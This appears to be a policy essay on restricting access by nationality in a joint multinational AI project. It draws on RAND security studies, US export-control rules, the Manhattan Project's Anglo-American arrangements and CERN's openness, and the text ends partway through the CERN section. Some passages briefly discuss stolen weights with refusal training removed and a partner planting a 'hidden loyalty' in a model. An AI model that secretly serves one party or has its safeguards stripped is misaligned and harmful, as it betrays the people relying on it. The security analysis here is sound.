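# Splitting access by nationality inside a joint AI project

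## What a joint AI project would hold, and who might be allowed to see it

In a joint AI project, several governments together sponsor, staff and oversee the building of advanced artificial intelligence. Its members have to decide whether every employee may see everything or whether some material is open only to citizens of named states, whatever vetting other employees have passed. The second arrangement is called a nationality split.

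As of late 2026, no group of governments was publicly known to run a joint project on the most capable AI systems, though several researchers have proposed one. The evidence on splitting access by nationality comes from governments that have shared bombs, fighter aircraft, a particle laboratory and a space station, and from AI companies that employ people of many nationalities. Seven cases are relevant, from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to a US order of June 2026 that cut foreign staff off from two AI models.

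### Weights, training code and safety findings

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers choose a design, called the architecture, and then adjust the weights using huge quantities of data until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights first. Producing them takes computing power, data and technique, and the reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using them takes far less. A thief would need the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a US cent for roughly 750 words of text.

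Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and much of that restraint is stored in the weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could remove it and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one case in which a leading model's weights permanently leaked.

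A dishonest partner could do everything a thief could, and could also tamper with the model. A state whose staff can change the weights might train the model to secretly serve one party (a hidden loyalty), leaving the other partners relying on a model that works against them.

Training code is the software, data recipes and settings that produce the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers a somewhat wider category, the know-how behind AI progress, whether it is in code, documents or people's heads. It reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a state two years behind in technique needs around eight times the computing to get the same result. A state that stole the weights would have one model,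 ready to run, while a state that stole the training code would have to train a model first but could apply the code to every later model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the recipe is of little use to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. This gives some protection against criminals but hardly any against a partner, since a state that can contribute to a frontier project probably has most of what it needs to run a second one at home.

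Weights and know-how also leak differently. Weight files run to terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access can easily copy them, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* noted in 2025. A project can keep them on a few guarded servers and let staff run the model through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. RAND thought most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights. Current practice is looser. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), building a model takes so many teams that many people end up with access. Know-how is harder to contain. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

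Safety findings are results about a model's dangerous abilities, faults, misbehaviour and incidents. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designed safeguards for an imagined project under the US government alone. She notes that the technical teams working with a model will learn of a danger first, so she would require them to report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing, and whenever the model shows an ability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk.

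A thief could learn which model to steal from a finding that it can help with a weapon, and how to defeat its safeguards from a record of the prompts that do so. A dishonest partner has more to gain by withholding findings. It could hide a result that would oblige the project to pause, or keep a newly found flaw secret to use against the others' copies of the model. Secrecy protects weights and training code from misuse, but most safety findings are useful only when they reach the people who can act on them.

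### Three ways to decide who sees what

Suppose states A, B and C run a project together. The data centre is in A, and B and C send money and engineers. The question is who may see the recipe for training the next model.

Under open access, all staff may read the recipe. Under need-to-know, a cleared person sees only what the job requires. Under a nationality split, access depends on citizenship. Country A declares the recipe open only to its own citizens, and officials enforce the limit with release markings, such as the American NOFORN ("no foreign nationals"), that state which nationalities may read a document.

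Need-to-know rules can be loose or very strict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the range with an invented example in which nationality plays no part. Dr. Chen, who selects training data at an AI company, wants to learn how well a secret recipe works with different mixtures of data. With no rule in force, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under informal need-to-know, the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary, which is all she needs. At the next level, the company divides information into compartments, each open only to a named group, whatever clearance others hold. It also uses codewords, signed undertakings and a log of every transfer. A stricter level adds separate encryption keys for each compartment. At the strictest level, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare her summary, a security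 officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her side on removable media.

Applied to the imagined project, the rules sort the same people quite differently.

| Who wants the recipe | Open access | Need-to-know | Nationality split (A only) | Need-to-know and split together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's training engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's training engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A's payroll clerk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
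| C's safety tester | Yes | Summary | No | No |

The last column shows the usual practice where secrets matter most. A payroll clerk with the right passport still has no need to read training recipes, so a security office that applies a passport rule also applies a task rule, and a person must pass both. The strictest of the five security levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues works this way. It confines the most valuable know-how to people "within a single national clearance regime", with no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign-national staff, and it bars people in the top compartments from working in any other compartment.

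The fifth level was written for companies, and a joint project could not adopt it unchanged, because A, B and C have three clearance regimes. The partners would have to accept A's, which would shut B and C out of the recipe, or build a common one. They could also stop at the fourth level, since the RAND team's added measures for know-how limit access to one country's cleared staff only at the fifth. The fourth level is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state intelligence services, and it relies on compartments, surveillance of insiders and travel rules. It would be a weaker defence against a planted employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call vetted staff a more direct protection against that threat, though still an imperfect one.

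### Passport, clearance, employer and place of work

The term "foreign staff" conflates four facts about a person. Nationality is a legal status. A clearance is a government's judgement, after investigation, that it can trust someone with secrets. In the United States, the investigation can take months or years and cover criminal records, finances and interviews with acquaintances. The employer pays the person's salary, and the place of work is where the person reads the material. C's safety tester might hold a clearance from C, be employed by a firm in B and work in A.

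US export-control offices differ on which of these facts counts. Under its deemed-export rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013, BIS justified the rule by observing that no way of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working "side-by-side in a laboratory".

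How a dual national is treated depends on how the rule is drafted. If an Indian citizen becomes British and keeps her Indian passport, BIS generally goes by her most recent citizenship and treats her as British. Under the US rules on arms exports, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, releasing technical data to her is an export to every country in which she "has held or holds citizenship", which includes both India and Britain. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these rules, sets out the two tests side by side.

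Naturalised citizens raise a similar difficulty. The deemed-export rule does not apply to anyone who has become a US citizen or holds a green card. For people who had changed nationality elsewhere, the Commerce Department's inspector general once urged BIS to go by country of birth, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The inspector general feared that people from sensitive countries were gaining access without scrutiny through a second citizenship or residency, but BIS refused to make the change.

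Staff on loan from a government are perhaps the most awkward group for a joint project. BIS distinguishes between an Indian engineer who has left an organisation on the Entity List, the department's register of foreign bodies under special licence requirements, and one who is on sabbatical from it. It treats the first like any other Indian national. A release to the second counts as a release to the employer, and needs a licence even for technology that India could otherwise receive without one. By the same logic, a release to an engineer whom B's defence ministry has seconded to the project would count as a release to the ministry.

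A person's employer and vetting can also help them gain access. In an advisory letter, BIS agreed to treat regular employees of companies registered under Canada's Controlled Goods Program as Canadian, including dual and third-country nationals who lived in Canada, had a Canadian work history and had passed a security assessment. The State Department made a comparable allowance for AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its rule, in the Federal Register, has a special provision for transferring classified defence articles to British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality.

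The rule "citizens of A only" is therefore incomplete until the partners agree who counts as a citizen of A. The definition matters a good deal in AI because, according to figures cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier researchers come originally from China, judged by where they took their first degrees. A test based on birth or past citizenship could exclude many people whom a test based on current passport would admit.

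### What B's engineer would notice

States might build AI jointly to share the cost and pool scarce specialists. They might also want mutual monitoring, meaning that each partner can notice, through its own people, if another is breaking the agreement. Mixed staffing, which puts nationals of several partner states in the same teams, serves both purposes.

Suppose B's engineer schedules work on the project's chips, and a team from A begins to train a model the partners never approved. RAND cited an estimate of thousands of processor-years for GPT-4. A run of 5,000 processor-years on 20,000 chips would take three months. In that time she might find jobs that match no approved plan, or chips that are listed as under repair but draw full power. Terabytes of files would pile up as the run saved its progress, and colleagues from A might start to miss meetings. She could notice all of this without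 reading the secret recipe, but she would need to see the whole schedule, know from experience what a normal week looks like, and have someone to tell.

But if A trains the model in its own building, she sees traces at best, such as copied code or engineers who vanish for a month. Even on shared machines, she could miss small breaches. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after the main training run typically use little compute, so a hidden loyalty added at that stage might barely change chip use. To catch it, B would need someone who sees the data and code for that stage.

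B's engineer also needs a safe way to raise concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes legal protection for whistleblowers and a channel for dissent in which a surrogate represents the person raising the concern, to keep that person anonymous. That design has a single government in charge. In a project of three governments, the hard question is whether B's engineer may report directly to her own. A has reason to object, since she could use a private channel to send home the recipe as easily as a warning.

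The two purposes of an access rule conflict here. Working side by side is the best way to learn a partner's secrets, as BIS observed, and for the same reason it is a good way to catch a partner cheating. If A closes the training team to citizens of B, it removes one way for secrets to leak, but it also hides what its own people do there. Need-to-know also limits what people can see, but because it assigns access by task rather than nationality, a compartment can still include a citizen of B.

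How much the partners lose by this depends on what they can still see from outside, and history is a better guide to that than an imagined project. We can compare the seven cases on four points: whom the arrangement shut out, by what rule (citizenship, clearance, employer, task or some mixture), what the partners could still check, and what followed. The last point needs the most care, because a record without known breaches means little if the partners had no way to find one.

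## The Manhattan Project: British and Canadian access under the Quebec Agreement

The Manhattan Project gave every worker, American or foreign, information only on a need-to-know basis. From late 1942 it also limited what Britain and Canada could learn, although both were allies and contributed to the work.

The national limits followed the project's technical divisions. A bomb needed kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium. Engineers separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, or by electromagnetic separation, which sorts the atoms with powerful magnets. They made plutonium in reactors, then called piles, some of which used heavy water to sustain the chain reaction. The uranium plants were in Tennessee, and the plutonium plant was at Hanford in Washington State. Scientists at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico,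 designed the bomb.

### Compartments for everyone

The project was compartmentalised before it had an army commander. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian science for the armed forces and adopted their security regulations. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, these required its subcommittees to compartmentalise information strictly, classify sensitive material and obtain clearances for all employees. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which took over the uranium work in November 1941, kept much the same system and applied it mainly to research.

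The Army took charge of the project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September, extended compartmentalization to almost all of its work. Employees worked under a need-to-know rule, in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Planners divided the blueprints of the production plants so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole. Manufacturers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers. At the electromagnetic plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Groves also applied the need-to-know rule to army officers, government officials and members of Congress.

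Laboratories that needed one another's results worked under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to settle what the two sites could exchange. The sites could share data only if it would help the work at both, and they could not share information about production piles, weapons or timetables. The agreement named the people who could take part. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

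Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer relaxed the limits on sharing information between groups and held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different parts of the laboratory discussed its problems together. Security around the site stayed strict. The Army ran it, a barbed-wire fence cut off the technical area, and from late 1943 censors regularly checked the mail. Even the relaxed rules were too strict for the physicist Edward Condon, who left after a month and complained that the project's secrecy policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

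### Conant's case for limiting exchange with Britain

Britain was ahead at first. In 1941 its scientific advisers, the MAUD committee, concluded that a bomb was feasible. That October, President Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. According to Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, Churchill sent a cool holding reply after two months, but Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, which compares the two leaders' files, concludes that the letter never got a direct answer. Either way, Churchill let the offer lapse while Britain still had something to bargain with. In June 1942 he proposed pooling everything, and the two men agreed on unrestricted sharing but put nothing in writing (International Churchill Society, 2013).

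By the end of 1942 the Americans were moving from research to factories. On 14 December, James Conant, the president of Harvard and chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of the OSRD, to argue for limiting exchange with the British. Wellerstein (2012) published the letter with a commentary in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. On 15 December the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, reused much of the letter's wording in a report to the vice-president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff. The report is available from the National Security Archive as *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942).

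Conant argued that the only reason for allies to exchange military secrets is to help win the war they are fighting. Britain did not intend to manufacture uranium-235 or plutonium during the war, so he reasoned that American manufacturing knowledge could not help it win. He added that ending the exchange would make secrecy easier to control just as the advances were becoming military secrets of the first importance. Conant saw nothing unfair in this, because the basic ideas were common to both countries, and if any discovery belonged to one nation it was plutonium, which he considered American. According to Wellerstein, Conant and Bush also suspected that Britain wanted the knowledge for scientific and commercial advantage after the war, a motive that Conant's letter does not mention.

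The committee also assessed how a complete break would affect the American work. British research on diffusion was useful but not vital, since the Americans had already decided to build without waiting for the British trials. Losing the help of the heavy-water specialists Britain was moving to Canada, including the physicist Hans Halban, would hurt the work but not cripple it. Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water and uranium ore. The committee thought it could manage without the Canadian heavy water but was less sure about the ore.

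The report set out three plans for the United States: end all exchange, share everything including staff, or share only what the recipient could use at once. The committee recommended the third. Britain would get open exchange on diffusion, research results but not plant designs for plutonium and heavy water, and nothing on electromagnetic separation or bomb design.

This plan applied need-to-know to a country. Groves's rules limited a chemist to the information their job required, but the committee based British access on what Britain's war production required. Since Britain was building no full-scale plants, a British chemist might get nothing, whatever their skill or clearance.

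According to Villa, the Americans virtually cut off British and Canadian scientists from December 1942 to August 1943. In February, Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments while refusing any information about its own. British officials came to see compartments as a convenient excuse for withholding things from them, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. They considered an independent programme but concluded that it could not produce results in time to affect the war in Europe.

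Canada had less to bargain with than its ministers believed. Mackenzie King, the prime minister, thought Canada had much of the world's uranium and heavy water. Villa puts uranium ore production before December 1943 at 6,500 tons from the Belgian Congo, 2,000 from Colorado and 690 from Canada, and he estimates that a complete Canadian embargo would have cut American supplies by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The United States had paid for the heavy-water plant at Trail, British Columbia, and controlled its patents and procedures.

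### What the Quebec Agreement promised

Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In return, Churchill accepted American wishes on the Normandy landings and gave up any claim to industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the US president considered fair. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving anyone else information about it.

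The agreement created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Its text, as given in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has separate terms on information for three groups of people:

- Members of the Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers had "complete interchange of information and ideas on all sections of the project".
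- Scientists doing research and development had full and effective exchange with those in the other country who worked on the same section.
- People who designed, built or ran large plants had whatever ad hoc arrangements seemed necessary or desirable for finishing the bomb as early as possible, subject to the committee's approval.

These clauses grant access by office and by task, and none mentions citizenship. But because Britain had no large plants, the third clause made its engineers' access depend on what the Americans thought would speed up the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that this was exactly the language Groves needed, and that Groves had suitable arrangements ready. British members of the Policy Committee could object to those arrangements, but even with Canada's vote they could only tie with the Americans, and the agreement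 had no rule for breaking a tie.

Canada had a seat on the committee although it had not signed the agreement. A letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that Churchill sent Mackenzie King a copy of the agreement "for his most secret information" and told him that Roosevelt had accepted C. D. Howe, Canada's munitions minister, as a member.

### Who could enter which site

British scientists soon worked most closely with Americans in the two fields that the December 1942 plan had closed to them. The figures for British staff come from *The British Mission*, a history by Fakley, a British defence official who drew on Britain's official account.

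| Part of the project | Exchange proposed in December 1942 | Access after the Quebec Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Unrestricted between the American firms and their British counterparts | British scientists joined early in 1944, and all had left by the autumn |
| Electromagnetic separation (Berkeley) | None | About 35 British scientists, fully integrated, most of whom stayed until the war ended |
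| Bomb design (Los Alamos) | None | 19 British scientists, none in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy |
| Plutonium production (Hanford) | Research results, no plant designs | Almost none |
| Heavy-water work (Montreal) | Research results, no plant designs, some heavy water for experiments | A British-Canadian laboratory with little American information |

The change came largely from James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and was senior technical adviser to the British members of the Policy Committee. After seeing the size of the American effort, he concluded that Britain should abandon any wartime project at home and lend its scientists to American teams. After that, Britain gained most where its people could be useful inside an American group.

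At Los Alamos, six of the British scientists headed joint groups and a seventh headed a section. Otto Frisch led the team that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made a symmetrical implosion possible. The British staff were banned from the plutonium groups, but most of them worked on bomb assembly or on implosion, the method for setting off the plutonium bomb. Wellerstein notes that they learned much about plutonium that way.

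*Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo 2023) lists fifteen British nationals in the mission, along with refugees from Denmark, Russia, Austria, Germany and Poland. American laboratories employed refugees too, including Leo Szilard and the German-born James Franck. Project leaders checked the backgrounds of recent arrivals more thoroughly, especially those from Axis-controlled countries, and then weighed the risk against what each could contribute. Birthplace therefore mattered less than which government had sent a person. A German-born physicist on the American payroll could work on plutonium at Chicago, while an English physicist at Los Alamos could not join the plutonium chemists.

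The British were almost completely shut out of Hanford, which Chadwick visited once. The Canadians and the British founded laboratories at Montreal and later Chalk River to work on the heavy-water pile, a route to plutonium. But the Canadians fared worse than the British, because Groves more or less excluded them from American information. Villa describes Canadian officials struggling to get supplies from the Americans for Montreal, and Canadian scientists being barred from the American plutonium plants.

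As a technical adviser to the Policy Committee, Chadwick had a right to complete exchange of information on every section of the project, which no British laboratory scientist had. He also got on well with Groves, and Fakley credits the improvement in relations after 1943 almost entirely to personal ties of this kind. Britain's view of the whole project therefore depended heavily on Chadwick, who spent most of his time in Washington.

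### What Britain could learn about American intentions

Britain learned a great deal about the project's progress. Soon after the Quebec Agreement, Groves gave the British a copy of the progress report he had just submitted to Roosevelt. They found that the project's estimated cost already exceeded a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds in 1943. From then on, British scientists at Berkeley and Los Alamos could follow much of the work firsthand.

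They also learned something about how the Americans meant to use the bomb. William Penney, a British physicist at Los Alamos, was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets. Britain formally authorised the 1945 bombings under the consent clause. But this knowledge did not give Britain influence. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) recounts that British officials tried during 1944 to raise with Washington the linked questions of using the bomb and controlling it after the war. Churchill rebuffed them because he wanted above all to bind the two countries together.

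American plans for the post-war partnership were much harder to discover. On 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that full military and commercial collaboration on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Six days later, Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" that Roosevelt had apparently negotiated such terms without the advice of the Americans who had studied the matter (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). In a further *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he recalled that the president had done much the same at the earlier Quebec conference.

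A British scientist with access to every site could not have found out what the United States would do after the war, because Roosevelt had not told the people who ran the project. Mixed staffing can reveal what a partner is building, but it reveals much less about a promise that one leader has made in private and his successor may interpret differently.

### How access ended

The Quebec Agreement's single purpose was to finish the weapon quickly for use in the war, and victory removed that purpose. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later summary by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, describes what followed. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium.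 The American negotiators doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack, and by the spring of 1946 the talks had collapsed.

Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own wartime work and was entitled to American help in resuming it. Truman answered that he had understood the memorandum to cover only basic scientific information, and that no one had told him it included the design and operation of plants. This revived the wartime dispute over whether to share plant information as well as research, but the two sides no longer had a shared deadline pushing them towards agreement.

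After the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the Los Alamos laboratory, the British scientists there could no longer read reports they had written themselves. The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

Uranium ore gave Britain a better bargaining position than its scientific work had. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Late in 1947 the Americans reopened talks, partly to get that ore. A January 1948 arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and allowed exchange in nine areas, but the Americans interpreted these more narrowly than Britain wanted.

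The restrictions could not remove what people already knew. Fakley writes that Britain's post-war programme would have been very different without the wartime collaboration. When Britain and the United States resumed nuclear weapons cooperation in 1958, they found that their designs had developed in remarkably similar ways.

### What Congress knew in 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the Army to the new commission and closed off most exchange with other countries. If Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, the agreement's secrecy led the United States to pass a law that went against its own promise.

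The wartime record makes this plausible. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Bush and the Army's chief of staff briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and that June officials briefed four senators. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the House briefing covered the project's history, its cost, the bomb's likely power and its place in Allied strategy. The account mentions no agreement with Britain. For the rest of 1944 the congressional leaders kept the vast majority of members from knowing about the project at all. In February 1945 Congressman Albert Engel, unwilling to approve the money without more information, insisted on inspecting the sites. He and four other House members toured the Tennessee plants that May.

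The agreement was still secret when Congress took up the bill. In 1946, American negotiators worried that the UN Charter would require them to register any revised version, and that publicity would damage the ongoing talks on international control of atomic energy. The British government published the text as a government paper only in 1954 (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States*, 1943). Arneson dates the administration's "full consultation" with the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to November 1947, more than a year after the Act.

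Most members therefore very likely voted without knowing of the agreement. These records do not establish what a few leaders may have heard in private.

It is less clear that telling Congress would have changed the outcome. The Truman administration had the agreement in its files and was refusing to share plant information before the Act passed. Lee describes a newer school of historians who think the Act continued American policy rather than suddenly breaking with it. In their view, the United States had sought a monopoly since the bomb first looked feasible.

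### Security gained and time lost

Groves called compartments "the very heart of security" and thought they made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that they had delayed the project by eighteen months, because no one had put together facts held in separate compartments. Franck conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

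The national limits did little to protect against spies. Wellerstein thinks events proved Conant right to worry about secrecy, because Klaus Fuchs, a cleared member of the British team, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. But employees of American laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago also gave the Soviets information, as did David Greenglass, a US Army sergeant at Los Alamos. A rule against British staff would not have stopped them. Groves did not assume that Americans were reliable, and he did not treat a doubtful record as disqualifying. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance because he considered Oppenheimer essential, despite a security officer's report that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party.

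Counterintelligence agents did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until late summer 1945, after the war had ended, so the lack of earlier official reports of spying there does not show that the laboratory was secure.

The evidence on lost time is thinner, and Szilard could not prove his figure of eighteen months, but an episode from 1941 supports part of his complaint. In Britain the year before, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. When their colleague Mark Oliphant visited the United States that August, he found that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, had what he called a "mild mania" for secrecy. Oliphant told the committee on his own initiative what the British had found, and in September he briefed the physicist Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley without official authority. Lee suggests that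 exchanges like these may explain why Roosevelt offered Churchill a joint effort in October, in which case the programme sped up because a foreigner broke the rules.

Nobody has measured how much the break of 1942–43 slowed the work. The Military Policy Committee judged that even ending exchange altogether would slow it only slightly, but the committee was arguing for restriction at the time. It also forecast a good chance of bomb production by the middle of 1945, and the first test came that July. This timing is consistent with a small delay, but it doesn't tell us how much sooner a fuller partnership might have finished.

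The British work at Los Alamos suggests what the project would have lost under the original plan. Besides Tuck's lenses, it included Penney's calculation of the height at which the bombs should explode and an experiment by Frisch that, in Lee's account, made a full test of the uranium bomb unnecessary. The official American history nevertheless called Britain's technical and engineering contribution "practically nil". Groves praised the British scientists but thought the United States could have managed without them. Lee agrees that the Americans would have built the bomb before Germany without them, but finds that the British contributed far more than their numbers would suggest.

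## CERN: a joint laboratory without secrets

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle-physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Two dozen member states jointly fund and govern it. Its founding members signed the treaty eight years after the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb, and they avoided the need for secrecy by excluding work that would have required it.

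### What the founders agreed

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to fundamental research, excludes "work for military requirements", and requires results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". The members therefore never had to decide which results each partner could use, as Conant did for Britain in 1942.

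The Soviet Union and its allies founded a counterpart to CERN in 1956, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), JINR allows people to use its results only for peaceful purposes. A laboratory can hardly control what readers do with its results, so CERN's rule, which limits the laboratory's own choice of work, is easier to keep.

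Under Article VI, CERN's staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to influence them. Governments exercise control through the Council, where each has one vote. A joint AI project that copied Article VI would protect its engineers from pressure at home, but it would make them less useful to their governments as observers. The article does not forbid staff from telling their governments what they see, but this matters little at a laboratory that publishes its results.

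The founders did not open their own national laboratories. Article III of the CERN Convention commits members to help people and scientific information move between countries, but each state may withhold information whose release it considers contrary to its security, and its immigration laws still apply.

### What a physicist can see

Suppose a doctoral student in Chile wants to work on ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Report from CERN* (Mnich, 2024), a set of slides by CERN's research director, mentions the documents that would give her access. Her country needs a cooperation agreement with CERN, and CERN had about 60 such agreements with non-member states in 2024. Her university needs a memorandum of understanding with the experiment, and she needs a personal contract of association with CERN. If she moved to a Swedish university that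 belongs to ATLAS, she would get access through Sweden while remaining a Chilean citizen.

Inside the experiment, she would work with data that outsiders do not have. Physics Today's *CERN ceases cooperation with Russia* (2024) reported that when CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024, it let about 100 doctoral students keep their data access for another year to finish their theses. They would not have needed the extension if the working data were public. She would also use her experiment's own software for identifying particles, because ATLAS and its rival CMS developed theirs independently.

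Colleagues check one another's work before the public sees it. In CMS's 2012 search for the Higgs boson, according to CERN Courier, review committees had to declare each analysis ready before the analysts could show its key results to the collaboration. Once a paper is published, CERN's open-science policy requires immediate free access to it.

CERN therefore gives finished results to everyone, while the experiments share unfinished work among their members, regardless of nationality. A joint AI project could share work among its members in the same way without publishing its results. For example, all its engineers could read the training code, while the project kept that code from the rest of the world.

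### Why openness costs CERN little

The claim that CERN's work has no military use is much stronger for its published results, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, than for the skills and equipment used to obtain them. In *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, the particle physicist Hryn'ova (2026) documents that JINR, in Dubna, trains specialists for and shares projects with local firms that make the cruise missiles Russia fires at Ukraine. She concludes that technology JINR's scientists encounter at CERN could reach the military by that route, though she does not trace a particular CERN technique into a particular missile.

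The claim does not hold for frontier AI models themselves. The same weights that help a chemist plan an experiment can help an attacker plan a poisoning once someone has undone the training that makes the model refuse. A duty to publish all results would cover the weights.

CERN's machines are also hard to steal, and even its data are unwieldy. For a neutrino experiment in the United States, CERN supplied the steel outer structure of a cryostat, a giant refrigerated tank. According to Mnich, it weighed about 3,000 tons, crossed the Atlantic on a cargo ship and needed around 150 trucks for the last part of the journey. CERN holds about a million terabytes of collider data, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, whereas the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. A state with a complete set of detector drawings would still have to pay for the detector. Similarly,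 a state that stole training code would still have to train the model, but one that stole the weights would have the finished model.

CERN's members also have little reason to fear how the others will use a discovery. If Norway learns the Higgs mass on the same day as Italy, Italy loses nothing except perhaps some credit. In a joint AI project, a partner might use the shared model against the others, or take the methods home and get ahead of them.

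That difference limits what CERN can show about mutual monitoring. Its mixed teams show that people of many nationalities can build very complicated machines together without passport rules inside the laboratory. But governments have hardly any reason to cheat at CERN, so its example doesn't show whether such teams would catch one that did.

Openness is practical for some AI work. In October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral AI announced plans for Flare, a model to be trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. It would replace some of the programs that now identify particles. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partnership would advance AI "that can serve the whole physics community and be shared". As long as it only does physics, such a model presents few of the dangers of a general-purpose one.

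### The wall between ATLAS and CMS

CERN's best-known internal secret lasted a few weeks. CERN's *Higgs announcement seminar on 4 July 2012* gives the account of the two people who kept it: Fabiola Gianotti, who led ATLAS, and Joe Incandela, who led CMS.

Both experiments were looking for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s. It decays at once, so physicists look for its debris, such as pairs of photons or groups of four lighter particles called leptons. Other processes leave the same debris, so physicists calculate how likely this background alone would be to produce an excess at least as large as the one they see, and they express the answer in sigma. By convention they claim a discovery at five sigma, a level the background alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. In December 2011 both experiments had hints of a new particle at the same mass,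 but the strongest reached only 3.6 sigma.

After hints like these, even honest analysts may keep adjusting their method until a signal appears at the mass where they expect it. Each experiment therefore analysed its 2012 data "blind". According to CERN Courier, ATLAS did not look at the region where the signal would lie until it had frozen its procedure. CMS set its rules for opening the region before it took the year's data, and opened it on 15 June. It found a four-sigma signal in the photon pairs and a three-sigma signal in the leptons.

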